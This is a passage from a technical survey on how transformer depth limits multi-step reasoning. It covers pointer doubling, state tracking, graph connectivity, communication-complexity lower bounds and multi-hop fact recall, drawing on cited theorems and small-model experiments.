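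Sanford and colleagues prove that to chain k lookups, a recurrent network needs either at least k layers or a width that grows at least as fast as N/k⁶. The proof does not depend on a conjecture, because it uses a known result about players who each hold one part of a chain of pointers and can exchange only short messages. The bound also covers Mamba, a newer architecture that trains in parallel but works as a recurrent network when it produces text. But the bound is weak for long chains. In a string of a million tokens, N/k⁶ is about 244 for k = 4 but only 1 for k = 10.

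Similar limits apply to two methods that reduce the computation attention needs. Performer approximates the table of attention scores with a simpler one, and Longformer lets most positions attend only to nearby positions and a few shared ones. Both need k layers unless they give up most of the reduction in computation. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) describes another efficient method that avoids these limits, solving the k-hop task with a number of layers proportional to log k and a width that grows more slowly than the string's length.

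Writing intermediate tokens is a less efficient way to make k hops than doubling across layers. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs at least k of these tokens, unless it is very wide. They leave open how many tokens a model with two or more layers could save.

### What small transformers learn

To test whether training finds the doubling method, Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers and about 0.4 to 4.8 million parameters. The first of the 100 input tokens was k, a random number from 0 to 16. The rest were random letters drawn from an alphabet of four, with no letter appearing twice in a row. Each main model trained on a laptop for 100,000 steps, with 32 new strings per step. The researchers then tested it on 100 strings for each k.

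Each additional layer roughly doubled the longest chain that a model could follow. The table compares two predictions with the results for models that had four heads and vectors of 128 numbers.

| Layers L | Longest chain with small error | Plain doubling, 2^(L−2) | Allowed by the theorem, 2^(L−1) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 6 | 16 (the longest tested) | 16 | 31 |

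Sanford and colleagues write that the threshold matches their formula of ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, but their models followed fewer hops than the formula allows. It allows three hops in three layers and 15 in five. The three-layer model's error was below 1% only for one and two hops, and rose quickly after that. The results fit plain doubling, which the construction achieves without the extra layer that its proof leaves out. Limited width or training time may also have kept the models from following longer chains.

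Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but took many more parameters. For example, the narrow five-layer model has about 1 million parameters, and the wide four-layer model has 3.2 million.

The attention patterns suggest that the models do double pointers. In the construction, the heads in layers 2 to 6 look back by 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops. In a trained six-layer model working on a 16-hop problem, the researchers found heads that looked back by 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops, and a head in layer 1 that attended to the previous letter. They compared the heads with the find pointers on ten strings and again found longer jumps in deeper layers. On the same 16-hop problems, a four-layer model had a head for single hops in layer 2 but no clear pattern in later layers, and it got 61% of the letters wrong. This evidence is correlational because the researchers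 did not test the effect of disabling a head.

Training on less data could lead to a different method. Models trained on only 3,000 strings did almost as well as those with unlimited data, but models trained on 1,000 strings mostly memorised them. The six-layer model trained on 1,000 strings still did well on three hops. It appears to have made one hop in each of layers 4, 5 and 6, without doubling. Its extra layers made a simple serial solution possible, which the four-layer model did not find.

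Altabaa and colleagues later trained small transformers on the k-hop task, and the models also worked on strings longer than those in training. This result makes it less likely that such models learn only tricks that depend on one string length.

### When the order of the facts allows more than doubling

In the k-hop task, the chain always runs from right to left. Tian and colleagues study a puzzle of letter pairs in which the chain can run in any order, and some orders let a model chain more hops than doubling would. They treat each position as holding a stretch of the chain. In each layer after the first, a position adds to its own stretch every earlier position's stretch that shares an item with it.

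After layer 1, each pair forms a stretch of one hop. In an unfavourable order, a position can join only one neighbouring stretch to its own, so the stretches grow to 2, 4 and 8 hops. The final position, which holds the starting letter, attaches one stretch per layer to the end of its chain. After L layers it has

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−2) = 2^(L−1) − 1 hops.

This equals the number of hops that Sanford and colleagues' formula allows, so a model can reach that number on these puzzles if its vectors are wide enough. The improvement over plain doubling comes from matching items instead of position numbers. The final position can look for a stretch that begins where its own chain ends, so it does not have to read from a position already in its chain.

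In a favourable order, a position comes after the stretches on both sides of its own and can join all three. Stretches then grow to 3, 9 and 27 hops, and the final position reaches

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(L−2) = (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 hops.

For three facts, the favourable orders put the middle fact last, as in 1, 3, 2. For nine facts, one order that works is 1, 3, 2, 7, 9, 8, 4, 6, 5, which repeats this pattern on a larger scale.

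| Layers | Hops in any order | Hops in the best order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 40 |
| 6 | 31 | 121 |

The best orders quickly become rare. Under these rules, a third of random orders allow four hops in three layers, but only one in 243 allows 13 hops in four layers.

Tian and colleagues tested the predictions on three-layer models, using test puzzles with letter pairs that had not appeared in training. A four-hop puzzle has a favourable order if the third fact comes after the second and fourth. The model solved about 90% of the puzzles with a favourable order, about 20% of the others, and 46.1% overall. No order makes five hops possible in three layers, and accuracy on five-hop puzzles fell to 25.1%.

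Width greatly affected accuracy even for three hops, which three layers should manage in any order. Accuracy was 11.9% with vectors of 128 numbers, 72.2% with 256 and 99.6% with 512. Sanford and colleagues' three-layer model, which also used vectors of 128 numbers, had trouble with three hops too, although the two tasks differ.

Sanford and colleagues' models had some success with chains too long for doubling. Sanford and colleagues explain that the models' vectors had more numbers than the strings had letters, so a position could store much of the string, and that with only four letters a model can often guess the answer. This fits better than Tian and colleagues' suggestion that favourable orders could explain the success, which seems unlikely because in the k-hop task the third fact always comes before the second.

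## How long an input can a given depth handle in state tracking and graph connectivity?

Tracking five shuffled cups and finding a path through a graph probably both need more layers as the input grows, but only a few more. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for both, where n is the input size. By their formulas, 32 layers can track any series of 64 rearrangements of the cups, and 80 layers can track 262,144. The formula for graphs allows even larger inputs, but the method needs so many extra tokens that a model would run out of room for them long before depth became the limit.

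### Merging neighbouring segments

In the cup puzzle, which has no pointers to double, a transformer can instead merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, merge the results in pairs, and continue until a single rearrangement has the same effect as the whole series. This works because the result does not depend on how the rearrangements are grouped, as long as they stay in order.

Suppose the input is six rearrangements, a₁ to a₆, followed by an end symbol. After the first level of merging, positions 2, 4 and 6 hold a₁a₂, a₃a₄ and a₅a₆. At the second level, position 4 merges the first two pairs into a₁a₂a₃a₄. The third pair has no partner, so the end symbol stores it. At the third level, the end symbol combines a₁a₂a₃a₄ with a₅a₆, in that order, to get a₁a₂a₃a₄a₅a₆.

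Each level takes at most four layers. Attention finds the segment to the left and copies its result. The feed-forward part then looks up the product of the two segments in a table, which for A5 has 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries. The rest is housekeeping. A layer can only add to the residual stream, so to replace an old result it has to recompute that result and add its negative. The method needs up to ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 levels, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and one more layer to turn the total into an answer:

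4(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) + 1 = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers.

The same method works for every regular language, since a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize it. Each input symbol maps every state to a next state, and the transformer merges these maps instead of rearrangements. A machine with q states has at most q^q such maps, so the lookup table does not grow with input length.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) had already used a tree of merges in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* to prove that transformers can imitate any such machine with a number of layers proportional to log n. They used the name "shortcuts" for solutions that skip the step-by-step simulation. They also found some shortcuts that need fewer layers. For example, two layers can track a walker on a row of squares with a wall at each end, however long the row or the walk.

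Liu and colleagues' general construction needs different weights for each input length, omits the residual stream and uses unusual position information. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid all three. They also give a looped version, which repeats one block of layers and works at every input length with the same weights. The block has eight layers because it must compute which positions are still active at each level, and the total depth for an input of length n is 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9. If every layer has its own weights, the designer knows in advance which level each layer belongs to, so four layers per level are enough.

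State tracking over solvable groups does not require the tree. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a construction that uses eight layers for each round of counting. The train on the three-station track needs two rounds, so 16 layers can track it through any number of instructions.

### How far 32 or 80 layers reach

Solving the formulas for n gives the longest series that each construction can handle.

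| Layers | Own weights in every layer | One block repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 4 |
| 61 | 16,384 | 64 |
| 80 | 262,144 | 256 |
| 96 | 4,194,304 | 1,024 |

Merrill and Sabharwal state in their introduction that 32 layers can handle a series of 107 rearrangements and 80 layers can handle 440,000, but these figures don't round log₂ n up to a whole number. With rounding, 107 rearrangements take 33 layers, because ⌈log₂ 107⌉ is 7, and 440,000 take 81. Their formal corollary guarantees only about 54 rearrangements for 32 layers and 220,000 for 80.

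Every four additional layers double the length, so the difference between 32 and 80 layers is large. One particular setting of the weights can handle these lengths, but they are not upper limits. Nobody has proved that 32 layers cannot track a series of length one million.

### What training finds for A5

Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of A5 permutations to predict the running product at every position. One set of models had vectors of 512 numbers and 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 or 24 layers. The other set had six layers and vectors of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers. For each model, they recorded n, the last position at which its accuracy was at least 95%.

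For depth d, the results fit

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93),

and for width w,

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98),

where r² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Doubling the length therefore took about five more layers, while doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements.

| Layers | Longest series by the fit | Longest series by the construction |
|---|---|---|
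| 6 | 23 | 1 |
| 12 | 55 | 2 |
| 18 | 132 | 8 |
| 24 | 313 | 16 |

The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the construction's four, as Merrill and Sabharwal emphasise. But at every depth tested, the trained models handled much longer inputs than the construction. Six layers were enough for about 23 rearrangements, while the construction needs nine layers for two. Trained models probably skip much of the construction's housekeeping, and their 512-number vectors may have room to merge more than two segments at once. They also had to be right only 95% of the time.

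Width is a poor substitute for depth here. If the fit held far beyond the four widths tested, a six-layer model would need vectors of about 2⁴⁹ numbers to match the 24-layer model. Theory predicts a similar but less extreme requirement, with a fixed-depth model needing width that grows faster than any polynomial in n unless TC0 = NC1.

These fits are a best case. Training on long series from the start failed, so Merrill and Sabharwal began with series of length 2 and kept doubling it. They trained three to eight models at each depth and used only the best. The paper's main text gives lengths of up to 1,024, but its appendix says the runs stopped at 128 or 512. Extending the fitted line to 80 layers would give a series of about a million rearrangements, but no model had more than 24 layers.

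Liu and colleagues also found that training success depends on luck. They trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 different machines, including A5, with inputs of length 100. For every machine, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy, but many runs were unstable and some got worse with further training. The successful models also made mistakes on inputs that differed from the training data. For example, a model that had learned parity from strings with about as many 1s as 0s did worse when the proportion changed. It had apparently learned to count the 1s and recall whether that number is odd, which fails for counts that were rare in training.

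Models do seem to learn the tree in training. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. They changed the first rearrangement in a series, then restored the model's original vectors at one layer, from the first position up to some later one, and checked whether the original answer came back. The number of positions they had to restore grew roughly exponentially with the layer's depth, as one would expect if each position holds the product of the last two rearrangements, then the last four, then the last eight. They found no sign of a model working through the series one step per layer.

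Some of Li and colleagues' models first determined whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible answers, and then used the tree to choose among the rest. These models generally did worse on longer series than those that used only the tree. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned.

A model that has learned state tracking at one length may not have learned a general method. According to *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers learn the task fairly efficiently at a single length but need much more data to cover several. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* reports a similar difficulty in 275-million-parameter transformers trained on programs with 8 to 256 variable assignments. They learned to track variables that a program overwrites with new values, but did not fully learn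 to track variables that it swaps, even at the lengths they had trained on.

Current commercial models also struggle with these problems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well when programs only overwrote variables, but fell to chance on harder problems once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These are reasoning models, so the test does not isolate a single forward pass. Depth probably doesn't fully explain the failures either, because the models also failed on programs that repeatedly add to a variable, a task that a fixed number of layers can express at any length.

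Language models may not use the tree on ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined how CodeLlama-13B tracks what is in a box as the contents change. The model gathered the relevant changes in parallel at the last token, rather than updating the contents from layer to layer, and made various mistakes as a result.

### Checking for a path in a graph

For graphs, Merrill and Sabharwal double the length of the paths that the model knows about. The input is a table with one token for each ordered pair of vertices, which is 1 if a link leads from the first to the second and 0 otherwise. The method computes two kinds of statement:

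- B_ℓ(i, j): a path of at most 2^ℓ links leads from i to j.
- C_ℓ(i, k, j): paths of at most 2^(ℓ−1) links lead from i to k and from k to j.

B₀(i, j) is true if there is a link from i to j or if i = j. Each round then applies two rules:

C_{ℓ+1}(i, k, j) = B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j),

B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) = C_{ℓ+1}(i, k, j) for at least one k.

The table shows which other vertices the method finds from each starting point in a graph of five vertices with the one-way links 1→3, 3→5, 5→2 and 2→4.

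| From | B₀ (direct links) | Added in B₁ | Added in B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 4 | – | – |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | – |

In the first round, C₁(1, 3, 5) is true because 1 links to 3 and 3 links to 5, so B₁(1, 5) is true. Likewise, B₁(5, 4) is true because 5 links to 2 and 2 links to 4. In the second round, C₂(1, 5, 4) is true because B₁(1, 5) and B₁(5, 4) are both true, so B₂(1, 4) is true, which means that a path of four links connects 1 to 4. The formula allows for ⌈log₂ 5⌉ = 3 rounds, but the third changes nothing because a path through five vertices needs at most four links.

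The transformer stores each B statement at the token for its pair. A C statement involves three vertices, so the method adds n³ padding tokens, one for every triple, as places to compute. In the first layer of a round, the token for (i, k, j) uses two heads to read B(i, k) and B(k, j). In the second layer, the token for (i, j) averages over the n triples that start at i and end at j. If the average is above zero, B(i, k) and B(k, j) are both true for at least one k.

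Before the first round, the model spends 17 layers preparing, mostly to calculate which pair or triple each position stands for. One last layer reads the answer for the two vertices in question. The total is

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers.

According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer with 32 layers can solve graph connectivity for up to 128 vertices, and one with 80 layers for up to about 2.1 billion. The padding needed for a graph that large makes the second number meaningless in practice.

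| Vertices n | Layers | Padding tokens n³ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 125 |
| 128 | 32 | 2,097,152 |
| 1,024 | 38 | about 1.1 billion |
| about 2.1 billion | 80 | about 10²⁸ |

A model that accepts a million tokens can fit a graph of at most 99 vertices in this format. A graph of that size takes 32 layers, so the other 48 layers of an 80-layer model would not help it handle a larger one.

Language models need even more tokens. The padding comes after the table of links, so the tokens for pairs have to read from later positions, which a causal mask forbids. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) get around this by adding a copy of the whole sequence for each layer, with each copy reading only from the one before it. For 128 vertices and 32 layers, this takes about 68 million tokens.

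### Which graph tasks need more width

Connectivity can be solved without the padding this method requires. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) represent a graph as a list of N items, its vertices and links, and sort common tasks by the depth and width sufficient to solve them without padding.

| Group | Examples | Layers | Numbers per vector |
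|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Counting links, checking whether a link exists | 1 | Proportional to log N |
| Parallelizable | Connectivity without one-way links | Proportional to log N | N^ε, for any fixed ε > 0 |
| Search | Shortest paths, reachability along one-way links | Proportional to log N | N^(1/2+ε) |

Finding cycles is also parallelizable, but its known methods need either padding or the wider vectors of the search group. The results for the last two groups come from the same comparison with computer clusters that gave the lower limit for pointer chains. A cluster can solve connectivity in about log N rounds with little memory per machine, and a transformer can simulate this. The known methods for shortest paths need more memory per machine, and so wider vectors. Ignoring constant factors, a graph with a million vertices and links would need vectors of somewhat more than 1,000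 numbers, which many current models have. But the constants in such simulations can be large, and Sanford and Fatemi's group do not calculate them for a model of ordinary size.

A single layer cannot solve connectivity, find shortest paths or find cycles unless the vectors' width times the number of heads grows almost in proportion to the input length N. If the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is true, a model with narrow vectors needs a number of layers proportional to log N for connectivity, even with polynomially many padding tokens. Transformers can count the triangles in a graph with fewer layers, in proportion to log log N, although they may need padding. For a million items, log₂ log₂ N is about 4.3.

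Sanford and colleagues left open whether padding could replace the extra width for search tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal's later results suggest that it can. With polynomial padding and depth proportional to log n, their idealised transformers can solve every problem in NL, including reachability in directed graphs.

Another way to avoid padding is to give each vertex one position and store its whole row of the link table there. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, analyse a simplified transformer that does this for undirected graphs. They prove that L layers can decide connectivity in every graph where no two connected vertices are more than 3^L links apart. With non-negative weights, the model must fail on some graph where two connected vertices are 3^L + 1 links apart. The limit therefore depends on distance and not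 directly on the number of vertices.

The reach triples because attention connects vertices whose recorded surroundings overlap. If each vertex's vector records all vertices within r links, the records of two vertices up to 2r links apart can share a vertex. Copying the other vertex's record then extends the reach by another r links, to 3r. But this method needs vectors with at least as many numbers as the graph has vertices, and in the simplified model the vectors double in size with every layer.

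Trained models reached the predicted limits. Simplified models with two layers were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 links apart, and those with three layers on pairs up to 27 links apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 links.

Whether a model learns this method depends on its training data. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 vertices, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-vertex chains, although no path in these graphs is longer than nine links. When the training data contain many paths too long for the model to follow, it reduces its error more by guessing that two vertices with many links are connected than by following paths. The same architecture also solved the two-chain graphs when the researchers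 trained it without graphs containing such long paths.

Sanford and Fatemi's group trained a transformer with 60 million parameters to decide graph connectivity, and its accuracy was 92.9% after 1,000 training examples and 98.0% after 100,000. High benchmark scores like these on familiar kinds of graphs do not show that a model follows paths.

A transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n probably cannot solve Horn satisfiability, evaluate an arbitrary circuit or decide whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence. All three problems are complete for P. Most theorists believe that polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows as a fixed power of log n cannot solve every problem in P. If they are right, even (log n)² or (log n)³ layers would be too few for these problems at some input lengths.

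## When does each further step cost a whole layer?

A further step takes a whole layer when the model cannot prepare for it before the previous step finishes. Pointer doubling chains k lookups in about log k layers because the text gives every item one known pointer, so all positions can follow their pointers at once. It fails if the pointers depend on something later in the text, which the causal mask hides. It usually also fails if the model stores the facts in its weights, because the intermediate items then have no positions of their own. In both cases, the known methods take about one layer per step. Some of these tasks provably need that many layers, but the proofs apply only to inputs or chains far longer than any that current models handle.

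### Two lookups in one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou prove in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that a single attention layer cannot reliably chain two lookups. Their example is a prompt that lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer computes its answer at the token "John". The query at that position does not yet contain the mother's name, Helen, so it cannot search for Helen's profession.

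The proof turns this into a game. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier knows the name in the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Even if Grace tells Xavier that the mother is Helen, Faye does not know whose profession he needs, so she must send her whole list. With n women and n possible professions, that takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer bits, at least two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier gets some question wrong.

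In an attention layer, each of the H heads adds up d numbers and one total weight over Faye's part of the prompt, with p bits each. Her message therefore has H(d + 1)p bits, and the layer must fail on some prompt if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

With eight heads of 64 numbers each, at 16-bit precision, the message has 8,320 bits, so the limit applies once n reaches 855. At n = 2,000, the layer gets at least a fifth of the answers wrong, averaged over all possible lists and questions. Prompts of this size are common, but the bound covers only one layer, and current models have dozens.

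The order of the prompt can add a layer even to a single lookup. In *Indexing* (2026), Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia study a prompt that contains n bits and a number i, where the model has to output the i-th bit. If i comes last, one layer is enough, because the final position can search for bit i directly. If i comes first and a neutral end token has to give the answer, small transformers need two layers, one to fetch i and one to fetch the bit. The order has the opposite effect on small recurrent networks. They need one layer if i comes first, but no fixed number of layers is enough if i comes last, because they would have to store all n bits before reading i.

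### When the choices come at the end

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends the one-layer result to any fixed number of layers. Its task, L-sequential function composition, resembles a train journey of L legs on which the traveller chooses a line at every change. Each leg has a table that gives the next station for every combination of line and current station. The prompt lists the tables from the last leg to the first, then the starting station, then the traveller's choices.

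Write z₀ for the starting station, z_ℓ for the table of leg ℓ, and w₁, …, w_{L−1} for the choices. The first leg involves no choice. Then

i₁ = z₁(z₀),

i_{ℓ+1} = z_{ℓ+1}(w_ℓ, i_ℓ) for ℓ = 1, …, L − 1,

and the answer is i_L, the final station.

Suppose the journey starts at A and the first leg leads to B. From B, the red line goes to C and the blue line to D. From C, the red line goes to E and the blue line to F. A traveller who chooses red and then blue ends at F.

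Doubling would require the position that holds "from B by red to C" to look up the next leg in advance. The table for that leg is earlier in the prompt, so the position can attend to it. But the choices of line come later, where the mask hides them, so the position can't determine whether the next leg goes from C to E or to F. It could store both, but with c lines at every station, looking m legs ahead would mean storing c^m destinations, which quickly exceeds the capacity of any fixed-size vector.

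The last position can attend to both the tables and the choices, so it can follow the journey one leg at a time. The first layer fetches the starting station and each later layer fetches the next stop, for a total of L + 1 layers. One attention head per layer is enough, with vectors whose size grows only as a power of log n, where n is the prompt length.

Without the mask, the first layer can copy the choices to every position. Each table entry then has a single known successor, so doubling works again. Chen and colleagues give an upper bound of 2 log₂ L + 1 layers for such a model, known as an encoder. For 16 legs that is 9 layers, compared with 17 for the leg-by-leg method. Moving the choices to the start of the prompt would also let a masked model use doubling, because every table entry could then read them.

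Chen and colleagues prove that a masked model with L layers cannot solve the L-leg task if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Hdp is the number of bits in one position's vector. The theorem holds for any fixed L, and also when L grows very slowly with n, roughly like log log n. Narrow vectors are enough with L + 1 layers, but with L layers the vectors' size must grow as a power of n. This was the first limit on transformers with more than one layer that does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

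### The game behind the proof

The proof again uses a communication game. Each table has its own player, another player holds the starting station, and another holds the choices. The players are ordered as their inputs appear in the prompt, and each round represents one layer. In a round, every player sends everything it knows to the players earlier in the prompt. Each earlier player replies with at most 2Hdp bits per token the sender holds, then forgets what the sender told it. This forgetting represents the causal mask, which keeps earlier positions from receiving information from later ones.

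In round 1, the player with the first table replies to the player with the choices without knowing the starting station. The reply is so short that many possible tables would produce it. If the true table is one of them, the player with the choices cannot base the next question on where the first leg leads. The replies in round 2 are therefore no better targeted than those in round 1.

Chen and colleagues repeat this argument for each leg. The tables for later legs are much larger, so no player can avoid the problem by passing on a whole table. After L rounds, many versions of the last table have produced exactly the same messages. The final player gives the same answer for all of them, even though two of them lead to different stations for some journey.

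This argument does not work for encoders, where every position can attend to every other. Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable limit for 18-layer encoders would also show that certain three-level circuits need more than a linear number of wires, which would have been a breakthrough at the time. The argument also assumes limited numerical precision. According to Kozachinskiy and colleagues, a 2025 result extends the one-layer limit to infinite precision, but nobody has done the same for several layers.

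State-space models, the family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba, can also chain functions at one step per layer. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) constructs one that composes k functions in k + 1 layers. As the model reads the table for one function, one layer picks out the right entry and the next stores its value.

### Why the theorem rules out no real model

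The theorem's exponent shrinks so fast that the threshold is close to 1 at any realistic prompt length. The table shows the threshold for a million-token prompt and the prompt length at which the theorem would begin to apply to a model with 8,192-bit vectors (512 numbers of 16 bits each).

| Layers L | Exponent 2^(−4L) | Largest Hdp ruled out at n = 1,000,000 | Prompt length needed for 8,192-bit vectors |
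|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 2.4 bits | about 4 × 10⁶² tokens |
| 2 | 1/256 | 1.06 bits | about 10^1,002 tokens |
| 3 | 1/4,096 | 1.003 bits | about 10^16,029 tokens |

A position number in a million-token prompt already takes 20 bits, so no usable model falls under the threshold. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) likewise describes the bound as applying only at astronomically large n.

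The theorem therefore separates two growth rates and does not predict where a model with 32 or 80 layers fails. Such a model may fail on much shorter journeys, because the theorem only shows when failure is certain. For a single layer, the bound from the mother-and-profession game is far stronger, but nobody has proved a similarly strong bound for several layers.

### Facts stored in the weights

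When the facts are in the text, each one has a position that can work on it. But if the model learned the facts in training, a question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" contains no token for the instructor, so no position can look up the instructor's teacher in advance.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, tested how well small transformers chain such facts. They invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as teacher and instructor, and linked each person to others at random. The training text contained a profile of each person with all the relevant facts, and questions that chained two, three or four facts. The test questions used new combinations, and the model had to give the answer as its next token. The main model had the 12-layer architecture of GPT-2 small and started from random weights.

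The model learned chains of all three lengths, but each additional hop took about ten times as many training questions.

| Hops | Training questions | Possible questions | Share used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 12.5% |

With half as many training questions, accuracy was only 4.9% for three hops and 6.3% for four. The researchers did not look for the smallest sufficient number of questions for two hops, so the increase from two to three may be larger than the table shows. In a smaller version with 250 people and 10 relations, the numbers for two, three and four hops were 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000.

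The main cause is the number of possible combinations of relations, which grows as 20^k. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples. On the smaller set, larger models with up to 770 million parameters needed about as much data as the 12-layer model.

Training on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and four-hop ones, reduced the four-hop requirement from 2,000,000 to 100,000. Mixing in the easier questions from the start left it at 2,000,000. This gives some support to Wang and colleagues' proof that easier problems help, but in this experiment they helped only when training started with them.

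### How many layers the learned chains take

Yao and colleagues also varied the depth, using the smaller set and an amount of data that had been enough for 12 layers.

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

If success means more than 90% accuracy, k hops took k + 1 layers. But these results barely distinguish linear from logarithmic growth. Models that double pointers in the text would also need three layers for two hops and four layers for three hops, but they would need only four layers for four hops. So the only result that points to linear growth is the 83% accuracy on four hops with four layers.

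Evidence from inside the 12-layer model is stronger. Yao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the intermediate people from the model's vectors, and found all of them only at the last position before the answer. They then replaced the vector at this position, one layer at a time, with the vector from a question that differed in one intermediate person. The replacement had the most effect in layer 1 when the first person differed, in layers 2 and 3 when the second differed, and in deeper layers for later people. The model was looking up one person after another, with no sign of doubling.

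In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe how much storage this method needs. With N people and R relations, k layers can chain k facts if each layer has its own lookup table for all N × R facts. For 500 people and 20 relations, each table holds 10,000 facts. Alternatively, each person's vector can contain every answer reachable in k hops, which takes on the order of R^k log N numbers. With 20 relations and four hops, R^k is 160,000. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model that writes no intermediate text cannot avoid this trade-off between the size of its weights and the size of its vectors, but their result does not show that k layers are necessary.

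### Could a model combine the relations first?

In principle, a model could combine the relations before applying them to anyone, as it can merge rearrangements of cups. "The teacher of the instructor of" is a relation too, and the next layers could merge it with another combined pair. If there are only five people and every relation rearranges them, this is the cup puzzle. It has a short solution because a merged series of any length has one of only a few possible effects. With 20 unrelated relations among 500 people, there are 400 ways to combine two relations and 160,000 ways to combine four, and the model would need to store the result of each combination for every person.

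Yao and colleagues base their lower limit on depth on this growth. In the question, all the relations come before the person's name, so under the mask their positions know nothing about the person. Whatever the last few positions learn about the relations must pass through L layers of H heads, each of which delivers d numbers of p bits. Yao and colleagues construct two relations that can be combined in at least (3/2)^k different ways over k hops, all with different effects. The model has to tell these apart, which gives

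L ≥ k/(8pdH).

The proof assumes that the attention weights do not depend on the person in the question, although they may depend on the relations. This fits the method they found, in which each layer reads the next relation from a fixed place. They see no obvious way for other attention patterns to help, but could not prove that none does. The limit also requires at least k + 2 people, so it does not contradict the short solution for five.

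Like the theorem about train journeys, this limit is much too weak to explain the experimental results. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, H = 12 and 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.18 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains with more hops than that. The evidence that each hop requires another layer at ordinary sizes comes from experiments on trained models, which covered only two to four hops.

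Facts in the weights do not always prevent doubling. The task of Wang and colleagues alternates between lookups in the prompt and in stored knowledge, but each prompt entry has its own position and the stored functions come in a fixed order. Each position can therefore apply the next stored function to its own value at once, which gives it a complete pointer to the next prompt entry. As a result, log₂ k + 1 layers are enough for this task.

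### A problem for every depth

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove that, for one kind of transformer, each additional layer makes a new problem solvable. The problem is to recognise strings of exactly k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. For example, aabbba has three blocks. A model with k layers can do this for strings of any length, but no model with k − 1 layers can, however wide it is.

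The transformers in this proof have a causal mask, no information about positions, and the same weights for every input length. They round all numbers to a fixed number of bits, except inside attention. Yang and colleagues show that such models are exactly as powerful as C-RASP, a small programming language in which a position can only count the positions up to and including itself that meet some condition. The condition can contain another count, and each level of nesting corresponds to one layer.

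To check that an a, a b and another a occur in that order, for example, a program counts the a's that come after a b that comes after an a. Each further block adds a level of counting. Yang and colleagues prove that one level is always too few. For any program, they find a stretch of the string in which all the innermost comparisons keep the same result, and they replace these comparisons with constants. This removes one level, and they repeat it until a single level remains. That level would have to detect the order of the letters, but a single count gives only the number of a's and b's.

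Trained models closely matched the theory. Yang and colleagues used a slightly easier version of the task, in which the model predicts which letters can come next, so k layers should handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. They trained the models on strings of 201 to 250 letters and tested them on strings of up to 400.

| Layers | Accuracy with the most blocks predicted to work | Accuracy with one more block |
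|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% (3 blocks) | 22% |
| 3 | 100% (5 blocks) | 37% |
| 5 | 100% (7 blocks) | 75% |
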